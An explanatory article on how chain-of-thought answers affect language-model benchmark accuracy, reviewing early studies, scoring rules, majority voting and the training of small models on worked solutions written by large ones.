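# Chain-of-thought answers from open language models and their effect on benchmark accuracy

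## What a chain of thought is and how a benchmark scores it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives its final answer without writing any steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the name because the text mimics a person thinking through a problem, whereas an explanation usually comes after the answer. They worked with very large models, most of them closed. By 2026, many models that anyone can download write long chains of thought unprompted. Whether the steps are correct is a separate question from whether they raise a model's test scores.

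### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The program picks one token, appends it and runs again on the longer text. It can take the most likely token each time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get a different answer on every run. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A model can have billions of parameters.

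*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explains why written steps might help a language model. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of calculation before producing each token, however hard the question is. If the first token has to be the answer, that is all the calculation the model can do. Writing out steps adds more calculation, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

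Language models are usually named for their stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it might follow a question with a second question. Further training on examples of requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers the question. A reasoning model has had additional training to write long chains of thought without being told to. Developers usually do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the correct ones, or through distillation, in which the model trains on the outputs of a stronger one.

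Whether a model is open does not depend on whether it writes a chain of thought or how a benchmark scores it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but developers often release nothing else. "Open-source" properly describes only models whose developers also publish the training data and code.

### One problem, five outputs

In an example word problem, a teacher has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 15 pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 pupils. How many does each pupil get? There are 48 pencils at the start and 33 after the giveaway, so each pupil gets 11. A scoring program might look for the number after the words "The answer is" and compare it with 11.

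| Kind of output | What the model writes | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer is 11. | none | right |
| Correct chain | 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. 48 − 15 = 33 remain. 33 ÷ 3 = 11. The answer is 11. | correct | right |
| Fluent but wrong chain | 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. Shared among 3 pupils, that is 48 ÷ 3 = 16 each. The teacher gives away 15, so 16 − 15 = 1. The answer is 1. | wrong | wrong |
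| Lucky chain | A box holds 12 pencils and there are 4 boxes, so 12 − 4 = 8. There are 3 pupils, so 8 + 3 = 11. The answer is 11. | wrong | right |
| Correct chain without a final answer | 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. 48 − 15 = 33 remain. 33 ÷ 3 = 11. To check, 11 × 3 = 33 and 33 + 15 = 48. | correct | wrong |

Four of the five outputs contain steps, two contain correct steps, and three are scored as right. A benchmark score is based only on how many outputs are scored as right.

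The fluent but wrong chain divides the pencils before the giveaway instead of after it. Its arithmetic is correct, and it reads as smoothly as the correct chain. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that their smaller models often wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and scored lower than they did with direct answers.

Chains that reach the right answer by luck seem to be rarer, at least when the answer is a number that is hard to guess. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers to school maths problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Of these, 48 had sound reasoning and two were right by coincidence. The sample was small and came from one model. Lucky answers are probably more common on four-option multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

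Nye and colleagues ran into a real case like the one in the last row. They had a model trace short Python programs line by line, and their scoring rule looked for the final value under the variable name "output". The model kept writing "v0", the name used inside the program, so its measured accuracy was roughly zero. When they changed the rule to look for "v0", accuracy was 26.5%, against 11% for direct answering. Applying such a rule is called answer extraction, and differences between the rules are one reason published scores of open models are hard to compare.

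### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring procedure. Six benchmarks recur in research on chains of thought. Three are mathematics tests on which the model must produce the answer itself.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems like the one about the pencils. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The test portion has 1,319 questions, all with whole-number answers.

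MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, put each final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so that a program can find it. Many of the answers are fractions or formulas that can be written in several ways. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that MATH scores can change by up to 5% depending on the evaluation code.

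AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. The 2026 edition had two sets of 15 problems, and every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on it, so the contest no longer separates the best models and is mainly useful for smaller ones.

The other three are multiple-choice tests. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions about everyday knowledge, with five options each. One asks where on a river a person can stand to watch water fall without getting wet, and the correct answer is on a bridge. People get 89% of the questions right.

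MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions across 57 school, university and professional subjects. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended the prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. The model has no chance to write out steps under this method, so the resulting MMLU score measures direct answering.

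GPQA consists of 448 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports human scores of 65% for experts in the field and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Most published scores are for the Diamond subset, 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%.

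### Accuracy and the CoT gain

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the program finds the right final answer. The CoT gain compares two accuracies of the same model on the same questions:

CoT gain = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy with direct answering

To measure the gain from chain of thought (CoT), researchers run a benchmark twice, once with CoT and once without. The gain is the difference in accuracy in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of 10. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large project to test many models in one framework, has a setting for MATH that includes worked solutions with the solved examples in the prompt. Prompting with such examples is called few-shot CoT. In zero-shot CoT, the prompt has no examples, only an instruction such as "think step by step".

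The CoT gain can be negative. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH so that, depending on the prompt, it could either answer at once or write a full solution first. It got 6.9% of the problems right with direct answers and 5.3% with solutions, a CoT gain of −1.6 points. The steps were often on topic but also often illogical. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowball effect, in which one early mistake leads to more mistakes in the rest of the solution, and thought that the steps might start to help once models wrote more reliably. Results from very large models supported this the following year.

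Small gains are hard to detect on small benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* runs each model four times, averages the scores and puts a margin of ±1.96√(p(1−p)/n) around the result, where p is the accuracy and n the number of solutions. A model that scores 50% on the 30 AIME problems over four runs has a margin of about 9 points either way. The margin for a single run of GSM8K is under 3 points. A five-point gain on AIME alone is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

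### Majority vote and pass@k

Because a model can draw its tokens at random, it can give several answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains, discarding the steps and keeping the most common final answer. This is a majority vote, though the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rationale that many different chains can lead to the correct answer, while faulty chains tend to reach answers that differ from one another.

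Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Cobbe and colleagues called this measure test@N. If each independent sample for a question has probability p of being correct, the chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10% of the time on a question therefore has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of giving at least one correct answer in 16 samples.

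The same model can still lose the vote. Suppose it answers 11 to the pencil problem in 10% of samples, makes the fluent mistake above in 40%, and scatters its other answers. Among 16 samples, about six would end in 1 and one or two in 11, so 1 wins the vote, and more samples make that outcome more certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. By the same logic, 10% would be enough given sufficient samples, as long as the correct answer is the most common one. The guide also says accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which cannot be true for questions where a wrong answer is the most common.

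Pass@16 is an upper limit on the accuracy that any method of choosing among the 16 samples could reach, because reliably picking out the correct answer requires already knowing it. A high pass@16 doesn't necessarily show that a model can solve the questions, since blind guessing on a four-option test scores 99%. The figure also depends on how success is spread over the questions. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each question on every attempt, its pass@16 is 81%. If it always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is 10%, although its accuracy is also 10% in the first case.

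Training can move the two measures in opposite directions. As Cobbe and colleagues kept training a model on the same GSM8K solutions, its accuracy with one guess rose slowly, while its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its samples no longer included enough different solutions.

### Written steps before 2022

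The practice of writing out reasoning before an answer predates the term "chain of thought". In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five answer options and a rationale, a few lines of words and formulas that lead to the answer. Before choosing an option, their network generated a small program that did the arithmetic and printed the rationale. It answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, mostly ones that need only one or two operations. Ordinary networks trained on the same rationales also wrote rationales, but scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

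Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the worked solutions in GSM8K, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. A version trained to output only the final answer solved 5.2%. The difference is not quite a CoT gain, because the two scores come from separately trained models. The model that wrote steps also had a calculator, which supplied the result whenever the model marked a calculation in the format it had learned, so some of the 15-point difference presumably comes from the calculator.

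Users of GPT-3 found on their own that it helped to have the model write out its reasoning steps. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern, includes forum posts from 2020 in which people did this for arithmetic.

Nye and colleagues had models write the steps in a "scratchpad" between the question and the answer. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they wrote out the school method as text: 9 and 7 give 6, carry 1; then 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8; so the answer is 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models did better. Some later authors distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought, though both are steps written before a final answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance,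 uses "scratchpad" only for a workspace in which later steps reuse stored results.

The scratchpad did not always improve accuracy. On Python problems written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the model that traced the program got 5% right and the model that answered directly got 10%. The scratchpad clearly helped on polynomials, where Nye and colleagues also tested a model with 137 billion parameters that had not been trained on the task. With four worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 8.8% with direct answers to 20.1% with steps, a CoT gain of 11.3 points.

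## 2022: step-by-step prompting works in very large closed models

Nye and colleagues had shown that a large model could learn a step-by-step format from four examples in the prompt, but only for polynomials. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google tried this on school maths problems, everyday knowledge questions and small puzzles, with the steps written as ordinary sentences. They trained no models, so every gain they measured came from changing the prompt.

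### Eight worked examples

For nearly all the maths tests, the team used the same eight simple word problems with handwritten solutions. In one of them, a server room has nine computers and receives five more on each of four days. The solution multiplies 5 by 4, adds the 20 to the original nine and ends with "The answer is 29." The prompt consisted of all eight problems and solutions followed by the test question, and the model continued the text. For direct answering, the prompt kept the eight problems but only the final sentence of each solution.

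The models came from five families. LaMDA and PaLM were internal Google models. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for programming, were available only through the company's online service. UL2, also from Google, was the only open-weight model. The first version of the paper covered only LaMDA, and later versions added the other four families. All the models used greedy decoding, which means taking the most likely token every time.

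These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent. The sizes of the GPT-3 versions tested are presumed, because OpenAI had not published them.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
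| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |

Codex gained the most, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%. The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's worked solutions and paired with a second model to choose among its attempts. PaLM 540B slightly beat that with eight examples in its prompt and no extra training, though it was about three times as large.

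Step-by-step prompting helped far more on problems that need several steps than on problems that need one. MAWPS, a collection of older word problems, includes SingleOp, whose problems need one operation, and MultiArith, whose problems need more than one. On SingleOp, adding steps left PaLM 540B at 94.1% and lowered the largest GPT-3 from 90.9% to 88.8%. On MultiArith, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since a model that already gets 94% right has little room to improve.

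Results were less consistent outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score by less than two points. It lowered the scores of two of the strongest models of the time, GPT-3 (from 79.5% to 73.5%) and Codex (from 82.3% to 77.9%).

### The claim about 100 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought improve accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Their own results for PaLM 62B contradict this. Its gain of 20.3 points on GSM8K is more than twice that of the larger LaMDA 137B, and its accuracy on MultiArith rose from 7.3% to 73.7% with a chain of thought. It scored higher with a chain of thought on eight of the paper's ten benchmarks, five of which test maths and five commonsense. The exceptions were SVAMP, another set of school word problems, and AQuA, Ling and colleagues' set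 of five-option algebra problems.

The figure better fits LaMDA, the only model family in the first version of the paper. Even within LaMDA, step-by-step prompting already gave the 68-billion-parameter model some benefit, raising its MultiArith accuracy from 8.7% to 32.4%.

An appendix to the paper states more cautiously that chains of thought hurt most models below 10 billion parameters. The GSM8K scores support this. All seven models under that size did worse with chains of thought, although the differences were only 0.8 to 2.2 points and the scores were already too low to fall much. On 1,319 questions, chance alone can move a score of 4% by about a point, so the result for PaLM 8B means little by itself, but a drop in all seven models makes the pattern believable.

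The paper includes only one model between 10 and 60 billion parameters, UL2. The size at which steps began to help PaLM on GSM8K could have been anywhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. That size also varied by task. Steps did not improve PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, but they raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a task that usually takes two facts and a comparison. A single threshold for all models and tasks does not describe these results well.

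### UL2, the one open-weight model

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter base model trained both to continue texts and to restore passages cut out of them. Its chain-of-thought scores appear in that paper and in the chain-of-thought paper, whose first author, Jason Wei, ran the tests. In the table below, ASDiv is another set of school word problems, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. On the five maths sets, the majority-vote column gives scores with the calculator.

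| Benchmark | Direct answering | CoT | CoT with calculator | CoT with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| SVAMP | 10.1 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 41.4 |
| ASDiv | 16.0 | 16.9 | 34.3 | 43.5 |
| AQuA | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| MAWPS | 16.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.2 | 51.4 | not tested | 55.7 |
| StrategyQA | 59.0 | 53.3 | not tested | 54.9 |

The calculator was a short program that ran after the model had finished, recomputing each equation in the chain and carrying the corrected result into later equations. It raised UL2's score on MAWPS from 19.1% to 42.7%, so in nearly a quarter of the problems UL2 had set up a usable calculation but got the arithmetic wrong. It added only 0.2 points for PaLM 540B, which made few such mistakes there. On GSM8K, the calculator raised UL2's score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, because the model's steps on those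 longer problems were mostly wrong in ways that correct arithmetic could not fix.

The calculator scores don't isolate the gain from CoT, because direct answering had no calculator. When neither method used one, CoT raised UL2's average score on the five maths sets by 1.8 points.

UL2 gained 17.2 points on CommonsenseQA with step-by-step prompting, more than any other model in the paper, while GPT-3 and Codex lost accuracy on that benchmark. Tay and colleagues also report a rise from 32.2% to 61.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions. The 32.2% UL2 scored when answering directly is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. UL2 may have already encoded many of the answers but often failed to produce the right option straight after the question. If so, the written steps improved its output of those answers more than its reasoning. Nobody tested this explanation.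 On StrategyQA, the steps lowered UL2's accuracy from 59.0% to 53.3%, close to the result of guessing yes or no at random.

Tay and colleagues called UL2 the first publicly available pre-trained model to use chains of thought successfully on multi-step arithmetic and commonsense tasks without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues printed the same UL2 maths scores under a caption stating that the method does not help until a model is large enough. Tay and colleagues' claim holds up for multiple-choice knowledge questions but is weak for arithmetic, because the average improvement of 22.5 points they highlight comes from adding a calculator and a majority vote to the chains and comparing the result with plain direct answering.

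Even after instruction tuning, UL2 did better on MMLU when it answered directly. Flan-UL2, Tay and colleagues' instruction-tuned version, scored 55.7% with direct answering and 52.2% with a chain of thought. They chose which version to release by its direct scores because the chains did worse. In a brief extra experiment, a majority vote over several chains scored 57.1%, compared with 55.4% for direct answering.

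### What the steps contributed

A prompt with worked solutions differs from one with bare answers in several ways at once. It makes the model write an equation, it gives the model more tokens to calculate with, and it puts relevant material into the prompt. To find out which of these mattered, Wei and colleagues changed the solutions in the prompt and reran LaMDA 137B:

| What the solutions in the prompt contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
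|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

LaMDA did no better on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before the answer than when it answered directly. This shows that the sentences helped the model find the right calculation, at least for problems of that difficulty. In one example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA had to write an equation immediately, it took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. When it wrote sentences, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period and correctly gave a total of 9. On SVAMP and ASDiv, where most problems take one or two operations, writing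 only the equation gave most of the benefit of writing full sentences.

The dots tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. Each solution in this prompt had as many dots as the equation had characters, and LaMDA's accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering. So a model that has never learned to use dots doesn't become more accurate by producing them. The test was limited, because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought and the dots therefore allowed much less extra calculation. Researchers later trained models on such filler tokens, with more mixed results.

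Worked solutions did not help when the steps came after the answer, even though the prompt contained the same text. Their benefit therefore doesn't come from reminding the model of relevant knowledge; the model has to write the steps before it answers. The effect is clearest on a puzzle that asked LaMDA to join the last letters of a first and last name. It got 5.8% right when answering directly, 77.5% with steps before the answer, and none with steps after it.

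The exact wording of the solutions made less difference in mathematics. LaMDA scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original steps, and 15.5% and 17.6% when two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems. A deliberately terse version gave 11.1%. Wording mattered more on other tasks. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy was 99.6% with one writer's steps and 71.4% with another's.

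### How small models failed

Wei and colleagues noticed that some small models often repeated themselves or kept writing without reaching an answer, so a scoring program had nothing to read. On AQuA, where guessing among five options gives 20%, the smallest LaMDA scored 23.5% with direct answering and 8.3% with a chain of thought. The smallest GPT-3 scored 0.9% on StrategyQA with a chain of thought. A model that always ended with a yes or a no would get about half of those questions right, so this one must have rarely given a readable answer. Part of the accuracy that small models lost with a chain of thought therefore came from failing to finish, and is weak evidence about the quality of their reasoning.

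Other chains had the right form but made no sense. Small models also failed at the letter and coin puzzles, even though the examples in the prompt show the whole method and the model only has to repeat it with new names. They were weak at arithmetic too.

Larger models made mistakes that were closer to correct solutions. The team read 50 wrong GSM8K answers from LaMDA 137B to judge how much editing each chain would need. In 8% the only fault was a miscalculation, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise correct equation, and in 22% one step was missing. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, usually because the model had misread the problem.

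"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examined 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B and checked whether PaLM 540B got the same questions right. The larger model corrected a good share of every type of error. One question was how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

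### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples were not essential. Its method replaces them with one sentence and runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step.", which the model continues. The second prompt repeats the question and everything the model wrote, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program takes the first number that follows. This second prompt sets the format of the final answer, which the worked examples would otherwise have done.

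Most of the tests used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Direct answering, eight examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot CoT, eight examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |

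The single sentence raised accuracy by 61 points on MultiArith and 30.3 points on GSM8K, most of the gain achieved with the eight worked examples. PaLM 540B improved by about as much on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%, and a majority vote over 40 chains raised its accuracy to 70.1%.

To raise accuracy, the sentence added to the prompt had to be an instruction to reason. Of 16 sentences tested on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" did best. "Let's think" gave 57.5% accuracy, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as direct answering. A remark about the beautiful day gave 13.1%.

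As in the earlier tests, step-by-step prompting did not help with everyday knowledge questions, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues found that the model often argued sensibly for several options and then named more than one. They also read 50 correct answers from each of two benchmarks and found faulty reasoning behind 22% on CommonsenseQA and 6% on MultiArith. Many of the faulty cases listed several options and were marked correct because the extraction rule took the first, which happened to be right. Correct answers with faulty reasoning seem to be more common on multiple-choice tests, though the extraction rule accounts for many of them here.

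The measured gain from CoT could depend heavily on the wording of the answer prompt. On StrategyQA, the same model scored 12.7% with direct answering and 54.8% with zero-shot CoT when the prompt was "The answer (Yes or No) is". With "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%. CoT therefore raised accuracy by 42.1 points with the first prompt and lowered it by 2.0 with the second. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so the 42.1-point gain mostly reflects direct answers that could not be read as yes or no.

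### Open models with the same prompt

A table in the paper's appendix lists MultiArith scores for versions of GPT-3 and for five models that anyone could download at the time: GPT-2 from OpenAI, GPT-Neo and GPT-J from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, OPT from Meta, and T0 from a research collaboration. Of the five, only T0 was instruction-tuned.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain |
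|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 3.0 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2.7 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| OPT | 13 billion | 3.7 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-3, base model | 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-3, base model | 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | +15.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | not published | 8.0 | 47.8 | +39.8 |
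| text-davinci-002 | not published | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |

None of the open models could do the problems, with or without the step-by-step prompt. MultiArith has 600 questions, so a score of 3% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and most of the score differences are no larger than that. The prompt did not help these models, but their scores are too close to zero to show that it hurt them.

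The sample outputs are more informative. One problem is to find how many packages of six can be made from 68 cupcakes after someone eats 32. The answer is 6. GPT-2 repeated the same sentence about eating cupcakes. GPT-J wrote "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on up to 25, with nothing after the numbers. GPT-Neo wrote actual steps, but they were wrong, and most were about putting a box into a freezer and taking it out again. T0 skipped the steps and answered 12. OPT's output resembled a solution. It divided 68 by 6 to get 17, then divided 17 by 32 to get 6, and concluded that there were 6 packages. The number is right, but both calculations are wrong, and OPT then left the final answer blank.

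The failure probably had more to do with size and training than with openness. The small closed GPT-3 did just as badly, and the largest open model in the test had only 13 billion parameters. The CoT gain also differed among the large GPT-3 versions, rising from 15.7 points in the base model to 39.8 and 61.0 in the two instruction-tuned ones. If all three have about the same number of parameters, as researchers generally assumed, further training accounts for most of the increase.

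The model size at which chain-of-thought answers began to help also depended on the prompt. PaLM 62B gained only 3.5 points on GSM8K (from 7.0% to 10.5%) with "Let's think step by step", compared with 20.3 points when it was given eight worked examples.

### Chain of thought as an emergent ability

In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey with the same first author as the January paper, made these results part of a broader argument about scale. It defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Accuracy stays near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then climbs in a way that extrapolating from the small models would not predict. The survey also called a prompting or training technique emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

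Chain-of-thought prompting was the survey's first example of an emergent technique, and it fit the definition unusually well because its effect went from negative to positive as the models grew. When LaMDA models answered GSM8K questions directly, accuracy rose from 2.6% in the smallest model to 6.5% in the largest. With chain-of-thought prompting, the three smallest models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, all scored lower than they did when answering directly, while the largest more than doubled its score.

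The survey's text puts the turning point at about 100 billion parameters, but its table of thresholds lists LaMDA at 68 billion for maths problems and PaLM at 62 billion for StrategyQA. For zero-shot CoT, the table lists GPT-3 at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues did not treat these numbers as fixed, and expected that better training data could enable smaller models to gain an ability. They also acknowledged that scoring only the final answer can hide gradual improvement in the steps. Later critics of the emergence claim developed this point much further.

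One row of the same table covers training instead of prompting. Nye and colleagues trained LaMDA models to write out the steps of eight-digit addition, and the steps began to help at 40 million parameters. LaMDA had to be more than a thousand times that size to benefit from worked examples in a prompt.

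## 2022 to 2023: training on worked solutions brings step-by-step answers to open models

Prompting alone did little for the open models of 2022. Training looked more promising, because Nye and colleagues had found that even very small models did better at long addition when trained on examples with written steps. A program could generate those examples, but solutions to word problems had so far been written by people. In late 2022, several research groups began using large closed models to write them.

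### How a small model learns from a large one

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, a large "teacher" model answers the training questions of a benchmark after the prompt "Let's think step by step". Their teacher was text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues had used. Second, a program removes the solutions whose final answer doesn't match the known one. Third, a small "student" model trains on the questions and the remaining solutions.

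The third step is ordinary next-token training. At each point in a solution, it adjusts the student's parameters so that the token the teacher wrote becomes more likely. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the solution, training lowers this sum:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | question, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

After training on enough worked solutions, the student model writes out its steps whenever it sees a question in the training format, even if the prompt contains no worked examples or instruction to reason.

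The program in the second step checks only the final answer, so in the pencil problem it would drop the fluent chain that ends in 1 and keep the chain that reaches 11 by luck. Ho and colleagues read the teacher's correct answers on Date Understanding, a set of questions such as what the date was a month before someone's birthday, and found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of them.

They then removed the faulty chains by hand, leaving 123 of 170, and the accuracy of their largest student fell from 60.4% to 55.0%. With 123 chains drawn at random from the original 170, it was 50.5%. Training on sound chains therefore seems to help more than training on faulty ones, but with so few examples, a student loses more from the smaller training set than it gains from the filtering. The test had only 111 questions, so the drop after filtering was six answers and the gap between the filtered and random sets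 was five. A student with 1.3 billion parameters had the same ranking of results, with wider gaps.

In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per question from the teacher and trained the students on every solution that ended in the right answer.

### Results on twelve tasks

The main students were three GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its online service. The table shows the largest model's percentage accuracy on ten of the twelve tasks. "Few-shot CoT" is its score before fine-tuning, and the next column is its score after fine-tuning on questions and final answers only. "Several chains" means up to 64 chains per question for MultiArith and SVAMP and up to eight for the other tasks.

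| Task | Guessing | Few-shot CoT | Trained on answers | Trained on one chain | Trained on several chains | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP | 0 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | not tested | 40.3 |
| AQuA | 20.0 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 24.0 | not tested | 34.3 |
| Date Understanding | 17.1 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
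| Shuffled objects | 33.3 | not tested | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| Last letters | 0 | 0.7 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 40.0 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 24.7 | 76.2 | 56.8 | not tested | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA | 50.0 | 54.7 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

The students did best on tasks with a fixed procedure and little arithmetic. In the shuffled-objects task, three people swap balls a few times and the model has to name the ball that one of them ends up with. The student beat its teacher there, but it had an advantage because it had trained on 525 questions of the same kind and the teacher had seen none.

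On AQuA and StrategyQA the students stayed near chance. The AQuA test has 254 questions, so their score of 24% is within the range that guessing would produce. On GSM8K, where guessing almost never works, they scored only 6.8%, and Ho and colleagues judged that even the correct answers were usually luck. For example, in one problem a man earns $6,000 a month and spends a quarter of it on rent. The student put the rent at $300, made several more mistakes, then halved the $700 that the man gives his wife to get $350, which is the correct final answer.

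On the easier arithmetic problem sets, the steps were often sensible but the sums were wrong. One student model added 44 new walnut trees to 33 existing ones and got 83.

Students trained on bare answers outscored students trained on one chain per question on five of the twelve tasks, including CommonsenseQA, where they led by 19 points. On the coin puzzle, even the 0.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 100% after training on answers alone, so a model trained on that task does not need written steps. As with the GPT-3 scores of Cobbe and colleagues, these differences are not strictly CoT gains.

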